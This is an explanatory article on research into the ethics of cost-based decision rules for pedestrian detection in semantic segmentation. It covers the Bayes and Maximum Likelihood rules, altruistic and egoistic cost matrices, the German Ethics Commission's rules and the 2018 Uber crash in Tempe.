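# Hanno Gottschalk and colleagues on the ethics of decision rules in semantic segmentation

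## How a network's probabilities become labels

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that any rule for turning a neural network's probabilities into labels assigns a weight to each kind of error, including mistaking a pedestrian for road. The rules engineers use by default already contain such weights, even when nobody chose them.

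The paper appeared at a workshop of CVPR, a large annual computer vision conference. Robin Chan, Matthias Rottmann and Hanno Gottschalk were mathematicians at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, and Radin Dardashti worked there on the philosophy of science. The other two authors, Fabian Hüger and Peter Schlicht, worked for Volkswagen Group Research, which also partly funded the three mathematicians through a contract on this subject. Chan had earlier been an intern at Volkswagen under Hüger and Schlicht, and later wrote a doctoral thesis under Gottschalk that included the work on decision rules. A carmaker was therefore involved in the research from the start, though the paper doesn't recommend particular weights for different errors.

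Gottschalk, the last author, began in mathematical physics and qualified as a university lecturer with work on quantum field theory. He then spent four years at Siemens Energy and twelve at Wuppertal. He has been professor of "Mathematical Modeling of Industrial Life Cycles" at TU Berlin since April 2023, according to *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*, a profile by MATH+, the Berlin mathematics network to which he belongs. His research there focuses on the mistakes that AI perception systems make in automated driving. He studies how to measure a neural network's uncertainty and what happens when a car's camera records an object that was not in the training data.

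### From image to probabilities

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as road, person or building. The result is a second image of the same size, with one colour for each class. Networks trained on Cityscapes, a public dataset of labelled street images from 50 cities, usually use 19 classes.

This coloured map is derived from the network's output. For each pixel, the network computes one score per class, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers read these numbers as probabilities. For a pixel near the kerb, the network might give 70% road, 25% pavement and 5% person. The usual notation for such a number is p(k|x), the probability of class k given the image x.

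Someone has to add a decision rule to turn these probabilities into a map with one class per pixel. For each pixel, the rule takes the list of probabilities and returns a single label. It is applied after training, so an engineer can swap one rule for another without changing the network, and the same probabilities will then yield a different map. This makes it unusually easy to isolate any value judgment in the rule. The choice of training images and classes also shapes what a network can recognise, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged, but those choices are hard to separate from the rest of the system.

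### The general rule

The confusion cost c(k', k) is the penalty assigned to predicting class k' when the true class is k. A correct prediction has no penalty, so c(k, k) = 0. The order of the classes matters, because c(road, person) is the penalty for overlooking a person, while c(person, road) is the penalty for seeing a person on an empty road. These values form a cost matrix, with a row for each predicted class and a column for each true class.

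A cost-based decision rule picks the label with the lowest expected cost. In symbols, it chooses the k' that minimises

Σₖ c(k', k) · p(k|x)

where the sum runs over all classes k. One goes through the candidate labels in turn, asks of each how costly it would be under every possible truth, weights those costs by the network's probabilities and adds them up. The smallest total wins. None of this is peculiar to street scenes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the same rule for machine learning at large.

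A small example comes from a later article by much the same group, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*. A network looks at a patch of an image and gives 60% for street and 40% for dog. Missing the dog is twice as bad as the opposite mistake, so c(street, dog) = 2 and c(dog, street) = 1. The two expected costs are:

- label "street": 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8
- label "dog": 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6

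The rule returns "dog", although the network gave "street" the higher probability. Multiplying both costs by ten changes the totals to 8 and 6 but leaves the label the same. Only the ratios between costs affect the label, so whoever sets them doesn't have to value a dog in euros or any other unit, but does have to decide how much worse one mistake is than another.

The calculation assumes that the softmax values are good estimates of real probabilities, which Chan and colleagues took for granted so that they could proceed with their argument. If an overconfident network assigns 1% to a class whose true probability is nearer 5%, the expected costs are wrong whatever cost matrix is used.

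### Two standard rules and the costs inside them

The default in deep learning is to skip all this and take the most probable class. Gottschalk and colleagues call this the Bayes rule, though many engineers know it as MAP, for "maximum a-posteriori probability". The name can mislead, because in statistics "Bayes rule" can cover any cost function. The group was interested in an alternative, the Maximum Likelihood rule, which divides each class's probability by its prior (how often the class occurs in the training data) and takes the class with the largest result.

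Neither rule includes explicit costs, but both are special cases of the general rule, and in both the cost of a mistake depends only on the true class. If w(k) is the cost of missing class k, the expected cost of choosing label k' is the sum of w(k) · p(k|x) over all classes except k'. That equals the sum over every class minus w(k') · p(k'|x). The full sum is the same for every candidate label, so the label with the lowest expected cost is the one with the largest w(k') · p(k'|x).

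If all the costs are equal, say w(k) = 1, the rule picks the label with the largest p(k'|x), which is the Bayes rule. The expected cost of a label is then 1 − p(k'|x), the probability that it is wrong. The rule became the default because no other rule makes fewer errors on average if the probabilities are right. It counts a person mistaken for road and road mistaken for a person as one error each. Gottschalk and colleagues call this equal weighting the "robotistic" valuation.

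The Maximum Likelihood rule sets w(k) = 1/p(k), where k is the true class and p(k) its prior, so missing a rarer class carries a larger penalty. The rule then picks the class k' with the largest p(k'|x) / p(k'). By Bayes' theorem, this ratio equals p(x|k') / p(x). Since p(x) does not depend on the label, the rule chooses the class with the largest p(x|k'), the likelihood that gives the rule its name. This is the class of which the image is most typical. Dividing by the prior removes the advantage that a class such as road gets from covering most pixels.

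The Maximum Likelihood rule can also be read as correcting for unbalanced data and leaving costs alone, since it gives the labels that equal costs would give if all classes were equally common. But on a real street some classes are rarer than others, and a system that applies the rule there behaves exactly as if its makers had judged the rare classes worse to miss. In a later review from the group, *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) treat the rule as a "way out" of having to put numbers on the costs, which is in tension with the workshop paper's argument.

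### How sure must the network be that it has seen a person?

With only two classes, person and road, the general rule boils down to a single threshold. Let p be the probability of person, so that road has 1 − p. The label "person" has expected cost c(person, road) · (1 − p), and the label "road" has expected cost c(road, person) · p. The first is smaller when

p > c(person, road) / [c(person, road) + c(road, person)]

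This threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. In the dog example, it is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%, and the network's 40% is above it.

*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, January 2019), an earlier study the group wrote without Dardashti, used a private Volkswagen dataset of European street scenes. The training images contained about 1.3 × 10⁷ pixels of person and 1.5 × 10⁹ pixels of "driveable" surface. Under the Bayes rule, these counts don't affect how errors are weighted, and the threshold for labelling a pixel as person is 50%. The Maximum Likelihood rule weights errors by one over the class priors, so missing a person counts about 115 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold drops to 1.3 × 10⁷ / (1.3 × 10⁷ + 1.5 × 10⁹), or about 0.9%, so a pixel to which the network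 gives 99% road and 1% person is labelled as person.

Many people would find 115 to 1 more sensible than 1 to 1 for this pair of mistakes, but the ratio comes from counting pixels, not from weighing the harm done when a car hits somebody. Chan's thesis, *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), gives about 10⁸ person pixels and 3 × 10⁹ road pixels for Cityscapes, which makes the ratio 30 to 1 and the threshold about 3%. Pedestrians are equally vulnerable in both datasets, but the Volkswagen cameras had also driven on motorways and country roads, where few people walk, so persons took up a smaller share of the pictures.

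A network trained on more motorway footage will also tend to give persons lower probabilities, which the lower threshold then offsets. In the ideal case the labels do not change at all. The rule works as a correction for unbalanced data, but it can be badly wrong as a measure of how serious each error is. Chan gives the example of walls, fences and poles, which are about as rare in Cityscapes as persons are, so priors for the individual classes could have made the rule favour static objects over human beings. The group avoided this by merging the classes into broader categories, among which humans are clearly scarce. This was a sensible fix, but it required them to know already which result they wanted.

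The 0.9% figure simplifies by assuming one prior per class for the whole image. The January study estimated a separate prior for each pixel position by counting how often the class appeared there in the training images. The threshold therefore varies across the image, and it can fall far below 0.9% where people were hardly ever seen. Pedestrians never appeared near the top of the frame, for instance, and a network that has learned this may overlook someone at the top of a rising street. The researchers smoothed the maps of these priors and set a floor of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero.

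Position can decide the label by itself. In a test they admit was artificial, the authors cropped an image so that a person stood where the training data had mostly shown information signs. The Maximum Likelihood rule labelled the person as a sign when it used one prior for the whole image, but found nearly all of the person when it used a prior for each position. Chan later wrote that the main difficulty is finding the "right" priors.

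The cost formula in the January preprint mistakenly divides by the prior of the predicted class instead of the prior of the true class. As printed, it would assign a high cost to predicting a rare class, and with the same pixel counts the threshold for person would rise to about 99.1%, the reverse of what the authors wanted. The workshop paper prints the correct formula. The error does not affect the experiment, in which the authors divided each probability by the prior of its own class, as the rule requires.

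### The Volkswagen study of January 2019

The idea for that experiment came from medicine. Heart disease is rare among the people doctors examine, so a rule that minimises wrong diagnoses overall will tend to classify sick people as healthy. The Maximum Likelihood rule produces more wrong diagnoses overall but misses fewer sick people. Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether the same would hold for pedestrians.

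Gottschalk and colleagues trained one network on 19,800 labelled images with 12 classes and tested it on another 200. The usual remedies for rare classes change the training, either by showing the network rare examples more often or by penalising mistakes on them more heavily. The researchers changed only the decision rule, partly because changing the penalties in training would distort the probabilities themselves. They then compared the two resulting maps segment by segment, where a segment is a connected patch of pixels with the same label.

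Recall is the share of true person pixels that the system finds, and precision is the share of pixels labelled person that actually belong to a person. Gottschalk and colleagues computed both for each segment and then averaged them, so a distant figure of a few dozen pixels counts as much as someone standing right in front of the car.

| | Bayes rule | Maximum Likelihood rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person segments wholly missed | 36% | 17% |
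| Person: average recall | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Person: average precision | 61.1% | 37.4% |
| Person segments predicted (368 in reality) | 289 | 857 |
| Information signs: average recall | 33.6% | 57.0% |
| Information signs: average precision | 67.6% | 36.9% |
| Sign segments predicted (1,349 in reality) | 686 | 1,592 |

The share of person segments that the system missed fell by more than half. A segment counted as missed only if none of its pixels were labelled correctly, so a person counted as found even if the network recognised only an elbow. This makes both rules look better than they are. Even by this lenient measure, 17% is a lot of people to overlook, and Gottschalk and colleagues called both figures "quite high".

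The improvement came with many excess person segments. The Maximum Likelihood map had 857, compared with 368 in the hand-made labels. Some of the excess may be real people split into several segments, but most of it must be false alarms, given how far precision fell. Overall quality also fell, as measured by intersection over union, the area that prediction and truth share divided by the area that either of them covers. Averaged over all classes and all test images, it dropped from 68.8% to 63.6%. This was expected, since the Bayes rule is the one designed to minimize errors of all kinds.

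Wherever person is the rarest class, the Maximum Likelihood rule keeps every person pixel in the Bayes map and may add others. If person has the highest probability at such a pixel, it must also have the highest ratio of probability to prior, because its prior is the lowest. In the test images, the person segments from the Bayes rule lay inside larger ones from the Maximum Likelihood rule, and much of the disagreement was along the outlines of objects, where the network was least certain. Elsewhere, the Maximum Likelihood rule produced isolated specks of a class in places where that class almost never occurs, because dividing a tiny probability by a tiny prior can give a large ratio.

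The gain looks larger when measured in segments than in pixels. In a later version of the study, included in the thesis, Chan reports that the Bayes rule misses 125 person segments entirely, while Maximum Likelihood misses 55. Yet recall over all person pixels rises only from 92.7% to 94.0%. This is because most person pixels belong to people who appear large in the image, whom the network finds under either rule, and the extra segments Maximum Likelihood finds are mostly small. An engineer who looked only at pixel recall could easily conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters.

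The same version repeats the test on Cityscapes with two public networks, and again recall rises while precision falls. With the weaker network, recall for human pixels rose from 76.5% to 84.9% and precision fell from 74.2% to 61.2%. With the stronger network, recall rose from 89.7% to 94.7% and precision fell from 87.4% to 71.5%. The stronger network lost more precision for a smaller gain in recall, and Chan suggests that the rule may suit weak networks better.

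Chan and colleagues suggested computing both the usual map and the Maximum Likelihood map, and treating the places where they disagree as a warning that the usual rule may have overlooked something rare. This takes almost no extra computation once the network has produced its probabilities. Nobody in the group proposed driving a car on the Maximum Likelihood map alone, since a system that brakes for every speck would be unusable. The Maximum Likelihood rule also leaves no way to adjust the costs of errors, because the priors determine all of them. Someone who thinks that a pedestrian still counts for too little cannot change that within the rule. For the workshop paper the group therefore went back to the general rule and wrote the cost matrices by hand.

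## Setting the costs by hand: the 2019 experiment

In the workshop paper, Chan and colleagues tested how much a segmentation map changes when only the cost matrix changes. They compared the equal costs of the Bayes rule with an "altruistic" matrix, meant to protect other road users, and an "egoistic" one, meant to protect the car's passenger.

### The set-up

Chan, who programmed and ran all the tests, used DeepLabv3+, a publicly available segmentation network already trained on Cityscapes. The test images were the Cityscapes validation set, 500 labelled street scenes not used in training. The network reached a mean intersection over union of 79.55% on them under the Bayes rule. The network stayed the same throughout the experiment, so every difference in the results comes from the cost matrix.

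A matrix for 19 classes has 342 costs to fill in, one for each ordered pair of different classes. The group reduced this to 30 by sorting the classes into six groups:

- road
- flat: sidewalk and terrain
- static: buildings, walls, fences and poles, and also bicycles and motorcycles
- info: traffic lights and traffic signs
- human: persons and riders
- dynamic: cars, trucks, buses and trains

The cost of confusing classes from two different groups depends only on the groups. Every confusion within a group costs 0.1, which is too small to affect the choice between groups. Because this cost is the same for all members, the most probable class in the chosen group becomes the label. The authors called the grouping a first attempt. It is coarse, since overlooking a bicycle costs as much as overlooking a wall.

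Gottschalk and colleagues suppressed the "sky" class because they saw no danger in overlooking it. They set the cost of predicting sky to 1,000, whatever the true class, so the rule gives sky pixels some other label.

The results cover two fixed regions of the image, street and sidewalk. To define them, the researchers checked which of four classes (road, sidewalk, building or sky) occurs most often at each pixel position in Cityscapes. The street region lies in front of the car, and the sidewalk region consists of two patches to the sides. A person in the street region therefore appears where the images usually show road, but may not be standing on it.

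### What the two matrices contain

All the costs between groups are 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The steps are large because smaller ones had little effect on the network's maps, as Chan and colleagues explained in the 2022 article. For most pixels, a well-trained network gives one class a probability close to 1, so doubling a cost changes very few labels.

Predicting road where there is a human costs 1,000 in the altruistic matrix and 10 in the egoistic one. Only the ratios between costs within a matrix affect the decision, so comparing how much weight the two matrices give to pedestrians also requires the cost of the opposite mistake, predicting a human where there is road. The table gives both costs for each pair of groups, along with the resulting threshold for predicting "human" when the only candidates are human and one other group.

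| Human or ... | Altruistic: human missed / false human | Threshold | Egoistic: human missed / false human | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 1,000 / 1 | 0.1% | 10 / 10 | 50% |
| flat | 1,000 / 1 | 0.1% | 10 / 1 | 9% |
| static | 100 / 1 | 1% | 1 / 1,000 | 99.9% |
| info | 1,000 / 100 | 9% | 1 / 100 | 99% |
| dynamic | 1,000 / 10 | 1% | 100 / 100 | 50% |

The egoistic matrix behaves like the Bayes rule when choosing between human and road, and it protects humans more than that rule when choosing between human and sidewalk. It protects them less when the alternative is a static object. A passenger has reason to fear a wall, so overlooking one has a cost of 1,000, while mistaking a human for a wall has a cost of 1. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 99% probability of being a person and 1% of being a building. The label "person" has an expected cost of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the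 label "building" has an expected cost of 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, so the rule labels the pixel "building".

This is an odd sort of egoism, because a car that mistook a pedestrian for a wall would presumably still try to avoid a collision, though it would not predict that the pedestrian might step forward. Gottschalk and colleagues described both matrices as ad hoc and said they were not meant to represent the two attitudes accurately. More extreme matrices are also possible.

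### Mixing the matrices

To look at positions in between, Chan and colleagues took weighted averages of the three matrices:

C = α · C(robotistic) + β · C(altruistic) + γ · C(egoistic)

The three weights are never negative and add up to one, so the possible mixtures fill a triangle with one unmixed matrix at each corner. The authors coloured one copy of this triangle by person recall and another by building recall.

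The triangles show that recall varies with the mixture, but it's hard to interpret a given point inside them because the paper does not state which constant the robotistic matrix used. That matrix gives the same labels with any constant when used on its own, but the constant affects the labels in a mixture. At the point halfway between robotistic and altruistic, for example, missing a human on the road counts about 500 times as much as a false alarm there if the robotistic costs are all 1, but only about twice as much if they are all 1,000. The thresholds for predicting a person are roughly 0.2% in the first case and 33% in the second.

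### What happened to persons and buildings

The percentages in the next table come from Chan and colleagues. The last two columns, which are not in their paper, convert these percentages into counts for every 1,000 pixels that truly show a person. With recall r and precision q, the network misses 1,000 · (1 − r) of these pixels and mislabels 1,000 · r · (1/q − 1) other pixels as person.

| Region and matrix | Person recall | Person precision | Missed pixels | False pixels |
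|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 2 | 1,429 |
| Street, robotistic | 94.98% | 89.87% | 50 | 107 |
| Street, egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 299 | 46 |
| Sidewalk, altruistic | 99.86% | 39.42% | 1 | 1,535 |
| Sidewalk, robotistic | 93.93% | 88.36% | 61 | 124 |
| Sidewalk, egoistic | 54.81% | 95.07% | 452 | 28 |

With the altruistic matrix, the decision rule finds practically every person pixel, but more than half of the pixels it labels as person are something else. In the street region, moving from robotistic to altruistic avoids about 48 missed pixels and adds about 1,322 false ones, or roughly 27 false pixels for each missed pixel avoided. In the sidewalk region, the ratio is about 24. Moving from robotistic to egoistic in the street region adds about four missed pixels for each false pixel avoided.

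The results for building pixels were what one would expect from the matrices. Under the egoistic matrix, building recall in the street region rose from 94.94% to 99.93%, while precision fell from 80.99% to 15.15%. The map there showed more than six times as much building as there was, and some of it must have covered people. The altruistic matrix also lowered building precision, to 22.56%, probably because it too penalizes calling road "static" less than the reverse. Under this matrix, building recall in the street region fell slightly, from 94.94% to 93.65%.

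Compared with the robotistic map, the altruistic map adds an average of 27 false person pixels for each missed one it avoids. Anyone who thinks a missed person pixel is more than 27 times as bad as a false one should prefer the altruistic map. But avoiding the last few misses adds far more false pixels per miss than avoiding the first few. The altruistic rule chooses person over road even when the network puts the probability of a person at only 0.1%. If the probabilities are right, nearly all the pixels it accepts near that threshold are mistakes. A milder matrix could probably have avoided most of the misses with far fewer false pixels.

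Later work by the group supports this. In *MetaFusion*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) moved in steps from the Bayes rule to the Maximum Likelihood rule and counted whole human segments on the same 500 images. With a DeepLabv3+ network of the same Xception type, the Bayes rule produced 774 false segments and missed 679 real ones. Moving 90% of the way to Maximum Likelihood added 540 false segments and avoided 149 misses, or 3.6 extra false segments per miss avoided. The full Maximum Likelihood rule produced 3,003 false segments and missed 421 real ones, which is 8.6 extra false segments per miss avoided compared with the Bayes rule. The last step, from 99.5% to 100%, added 784 false segments and avoided four misses.

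The number of false segments added for each miss avoided also depends on the network. With a weaker one, MobileNetV2, the full move to Maximum Likelihood added 11.1. To reduce this number, Chan and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model to recognise segments that were probably false, using signs such as the network's uncertainty and whether a bicycle lay next to the supposed human. Wherever this model rejected a segment, they went back to the Bayes label. For the Xception network, this reduced the number from 8.6 to 2.9, although the filter also rejected some segments that showed real people and left 508 segments missed.

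### How far the pixel figures reach

According to the workshop paper, the network made errors only on people who were partly hidden, for example behind a car or around a corner, and mostly missed small parts of them. This makes the robotistic recall of 95% seem less alarming, since the 50 missed pixels in every thousand mostly belong to people whom the network otherwise found. The result is still not wholly reassuring, because a person about to step out from behind a parked car is also partly hidden.

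Pixel recall can also hide missed people, as it did in Chan's thesis. In the 2022 article, Chan and colleagues used a different network, with a WideResNet38 backbone, and counted a person as detected only if the network found more than half of that person's pixels. The Bayes rule found 91.8% of all human pixels in the validation images. It still overlooked 90 of the 817 people (11%) within 20.6 metres of the car, the assumed braking distance at 30 km/h.

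Gottschalk and colleagues wrote that the egoistic matrix "almost completely refuses to predict the class person", but in the street region it still labelled 70% of person pixels correctly. The remark comes from their analysis of whole segments, for which they gave heat maps of where in the frame the errors occurred, but no totals.

Recall also doesn't measure which wrong label a person received. Under the egoistic matrix, most of the lost person pixels probably became static objects, which a car would avoid anyway. If they had become road, the same recall of 70% would be far more dangerous. The experiment doesn't show how much this matters, because it ended with the labelled image. It didn't simulate a car braking or planning a route, and it included no radar or lidar to detect what the camera missed. The open questions Chan and colleagues listed included the effect on route planning and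 on the combination of sensors, and how to adapt a cost matrix to the priors.

The experiment used one network and one dataset, so there is little reason to expect the exact percentages to hold elsewhere. But changing the costs raised person recall from 70% to nearly 100% without changing the network, and this kind of effect does carry over. It follows from the general rule wherever a network is unsure, and the experiment shows that even a good network is unsure often enough for the choice of costs to matter.

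### Recognising a badly set matrix

Precision alone would mislead a safety assessor who has a system's maps and probabilities but not its cost matrix. The egoistic matrix has the highest person precision of the three because it labels a pixel as person only when the network gives that class a very high probability. High precision with low recall suggests that the matrix penalizes missing a person too lightly. Recall close to 100% with precision below one half suggests that it penalizes false alarms too lightly, and the 2022 article treats low precision as a sign of a car that keeps braking when no one is there.

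Low recall can also come from a poor network. To check whether the network or the cost matrix is the cause, the assessor can apply the Bayes rule to the same probabilities and compare the maps. If person recall jumps from 70% to 95%, the matrix caused the low recall. If it barely changes, the network probably gave the missed people low probabilities. A building precision of 15% would also reveal the egoistic matrix, even to somebody who had never checked the figures for persons.

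The assessor should then count whole segments, both real ones that were missed entirely and false ones, which Rottmann and colleagues define as predicted segments that don't overlap any real segment of the same class. Pixel counts can't show whether the altruistic map's 1,429 false pixels form a thick outline around real pedestrians or many pedestrians who don't exist. The outline would be tolerable, but the nonexistent pedestrians would make the car brake. The heat maps in the workshop paper show many false person segments under the altruistic matrix and hardly any real ones missed entirely.

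Ranking decision rules by a single overall score can favour the one that overlooks more people. In the MetaFusion tests, the Xception network's mean intersection over union was 75.3% under the Bayes rule and 70.5% under Maximum Likelihood, even though the Bayes rule overlooks more people.

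## The ethical argument and who answers for the choice

Chan and colleagues did not try to settle which cost matrix is right. Their ethical argument is about why somebody has to choose one, and it has four steps:

1. A segmentation network produces probabilities, so a car that needs labels also needs a decision rule.
2. Every rule they considered implies a cost for each confusion, even if its formula mentions none.
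3. Different costs lead to different errors and, over enough driving, to different harms.
4. Choosing a rule therefore means weighing human lives against other considerations, which is partly a moral matter. Keeping the default is a choice of this kind too.

The second step holds for any rule that anyone would seriously propose. Some rules fit no cost matrix, such as labelling a pixel "person" only when the probability is between 20% and 40%. Such a rule still trades off missed people against false alarms, but in a way that makes no sense.

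The third step has the least evidence. The experiment produced only labelled images, so the link from errors to injuries is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The size of the effect also depends on the network. If a network gave a single class a probability of 1 at each pixel, all cost matrices would produce the same map. Chan and colleagues wrote that technical progress won't remove the need for a decision rule. That is true as long as some pixels remain uncertain, but progress can make the choice of rule matter less.

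The car treats all errors as equally bad whether or not anyone meant it to, so the engineer's intentions make no difference to pedestrians. An engineer who has never heard of confusion costs might still object to the fourth step by arguing that you can't make a moral choice without noticing it, and that may be a fair defence against blame.

The dilemma in the paper's title comes from having to put a number on how much worse one error is than another. Most people would agree that overlooking a pedestrian is worse than braking unnecessarily, but nobody can show whether it is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse, and some ethicists refuse to weigh lives at all. Refusing doesn't avoid the choice, because the default rule already treats the two errors as equally bad.

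### An older argument about accepting hypotheses

Philosophers of science had made much the same argument about scientists, although the workshop paper doesn't cite them. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough, and how probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The formula for the threshold at which a pixel is labelled "person" applies the same idea, since the threshold falls as missing a person is treated as a worse mistake.

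Rudner also noticed that conventions can hide such judgments. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of error, and he quoted a textbook's statement that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. The Bayes rule plays a similar role in deep learning. Rudner added that his claim was about what accepting a hypothesis involves, not what goes on in scientists' heads. The claim that a default rule contains a value judgment is best read the same way.

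In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas developed this line of thought, known as the argument from inductive risk. One of her examples was pathologists deciding whether slides of rat liver showed tumours, which is also a problem of labelling images. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, which cites her article, likewise argues that formulating the evidence already involves weighing errors. The rest of the car's software uses a segmentation map as this kind of evidence. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (2021), Karaca extended the argument to machine learning, using models that classify patients as sick or healthy. Karaca argued that value judgments are made in constructing the model, and Chan and colleagues showed that some remain even after training.

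### Rules, consequences and polls

Chan and colleagues described three ways to justify a decision rule, and endorsed none of them.

One can argue that a rule is right in itself, whatever its consequences. Gottschalk and colleagues take their example from the German Ethics Commission on automated driving, which wrote in 2017 that protecting individuals takes precedence over "all other utilitarian considerations". A strict reading might require a cost function that never allows the network to mistake a human for anything else.

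That reading fails mathematically. Forbidding the mistake outright would require an infinite cost for missing a human. But softmax probabilities are never zero, so every pixel has at least a tiny probability of showing a human. Any other label then has an infinite expected cost, so the rule labels the road, the buildings and the sky as human, and the car could never move. Chan and colleagues allowed only finite costs and did not discuss this case, though it follows from their formula. A real computer rounds some tiny probabilities to zero, but then where the car may drive would depend on rounding errors.

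A very large finite cost has nearly the same effect. If missing a human is a million times as bad as a false alarm, a pixel needs only a one-in-a-million probability of being human to get that label. At 1,000 to 1, the altruistic matrix already produced more false person pixels than true ones. One could instead ignore probabilities below some floor, such as 0.01%, but somebody would have to choose the floor, which is the same decision about how much risk to accept.

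Someone who judges a rule by its consequences would compare the errors that different matrices produce, as the experiment did. They would also need to know how often a missed pedestrian leads to a collision and how often needless braking causes a rear-end collision. Better data would narrow the moral question, but they would still have to decide how many whiplash injuries are as bad as one death.

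The last approach is to ask people and follow the majority. Chan and colleagues warned that answers may differ strongly between cultures, as they had in the Moral Machine experiment, a huge online survey about unavoidable crashes. In their 2022 article, they added that what most people think doesn't establish what is right. Following the majority could systematically disadvantage vulnerable minorities, and using a separate matrix for each region could lead to moral relativism.

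### What the German Ethics Commission's rules allow

BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. BMVI, then the German transport ministry, had appointed the commission's 14 members under a former constitutional judge. They included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and Volkswagen's head of research and development. In 2022, Gottschalk's group examined what the rules imply for a cost matrix. None of the German, European or international commissions it looked at had explicitly mentioned the problem of decision rules.

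The sentence about protecting individuals belongs to rule 2, and the rest of that rule makes the strict reading unlikely. It permits automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks" in the rule's wording. A car that detects humans everywhere would never drive, so it would not reduce harm. Rule 3 also allows for some remaining risks.

Rule 5 asks for defensive driving that poses "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". Chan and colleagues objected that this sounds like minimising one quantity, when several values compete, including whether the car remains usable.

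Rule 7 concerns dangerous situations that have become unavoidable. The car must then accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The group suggested translating this into strongly asymmetric costs, with humans far above everything else. The translation is not quite exact, because Rule 7 applies when the car has recognised both a person and, say, a parked van, whereas a cost matrix deals with doubt about whether there is a person at all. The rule does seem to favour a high cost for missing humans, but it gives no figure.

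Under Rule 9, victims may not be offset against one another, but "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". To apply the rule, Chan and colleagues distinguished the choice of a cost matrix from its results in particular accidents. Setting costs by deciding who should die in a given accident would be offsetting, while choosing a matrix because it reduces injuries overall would be general programming, since nobody knows in advance whom it will save or harm. The Commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

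This distinction is sensible, but the Commission wrote that general programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure", which is hard to achieve. Chan and colleagues quoted these words but concluded that a matrix is acceptable if it reduces injuries overall, which is a weaker requirement. A matrix that favours pedestrians may slightly raise the risk for passengers, because their car brakes unnecessarily more often. Even if the matrix assigns the same cost to all humans, a network may recognise some people less reliably than others. Taken literally, the Commission's condition would probably rule out most changes to a cost matrix.

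The egoistic matrix is also hard to reconcile with the end of Rule 9, which says that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The Commission did not expect passengers to sacrifice themselves, but this matrix gives up recognising pedestrians in order to protect the passenger.

The European Commission expert group's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) was more open to treating people differently. According to Chan and colleagues, it would let cars behave differently around vulnerable groups, such as wheelchair users, to correct existing inequalities on the road. A network could distinguish these groups only if it had classes for them, and Cityscapes has none. The German rule prohibits distinctions by physical constitution in unavoidable accidents, so a manufacturer that added such a class would need to show that it used the class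 only to make the car drive more carefully.

### Could perception leave the decision to planning?

The most serious objection is that a perception system could pass its probabilities to the planner, the software that chooses how the car moves, without deciding anything itself. Only the planner would then need to account for how bad each possible outcome is.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered Rudner in a similar way. He argued that scientists should do no more than assign probabilities to hypotheses, because how serious a mistake is depends on what someone does with the hypothesis. We might be sure enough that a vaccine contains no live polio virus to give it to monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it.

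Jeffrey's point applies well to pixels. Mistaking a person for road is disastrous ten metres ahead of a fast car and nearly harmless a hundred metres ahead of a slow one, yet the cost matrix gives both mistakes the same penalty. A planner can take speed and distance into account, and it also has more options. Jeffrey remarked that someone who tries the ice on a lake can't arrange to fall in only part way, but a car that estimates a 5% chance of a pedestrian can slow down a little and look again.

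There is a good case for leaving the planner to weigh the errors, but at some probability it has to brake hard, and that threshold still depends on how much worse it is to hit someone than to brake for nothing. Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. This is debatable as a claim about all of science, but somebody has to decide that a network's softmax values are reliable enough for a planner to use.

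The volume of data is also a practical limit. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so passing on 19 probabilities for each would mean roughly 40 million numbers per image. Engineers will usually want to summarise them, and any summary loses some information about the uncertainty.

A fatal crash shows what the trade-off can look like on the road. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The workshop paper links most deadly accidents involving self-driving cars to poor perception, citing the preliminary report on this crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later gave a fuller account in its final report.

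The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as a new object and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact.

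Even then it didn't brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so it had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in any emergency, to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. By then, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake at full force just to reduce the impact. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

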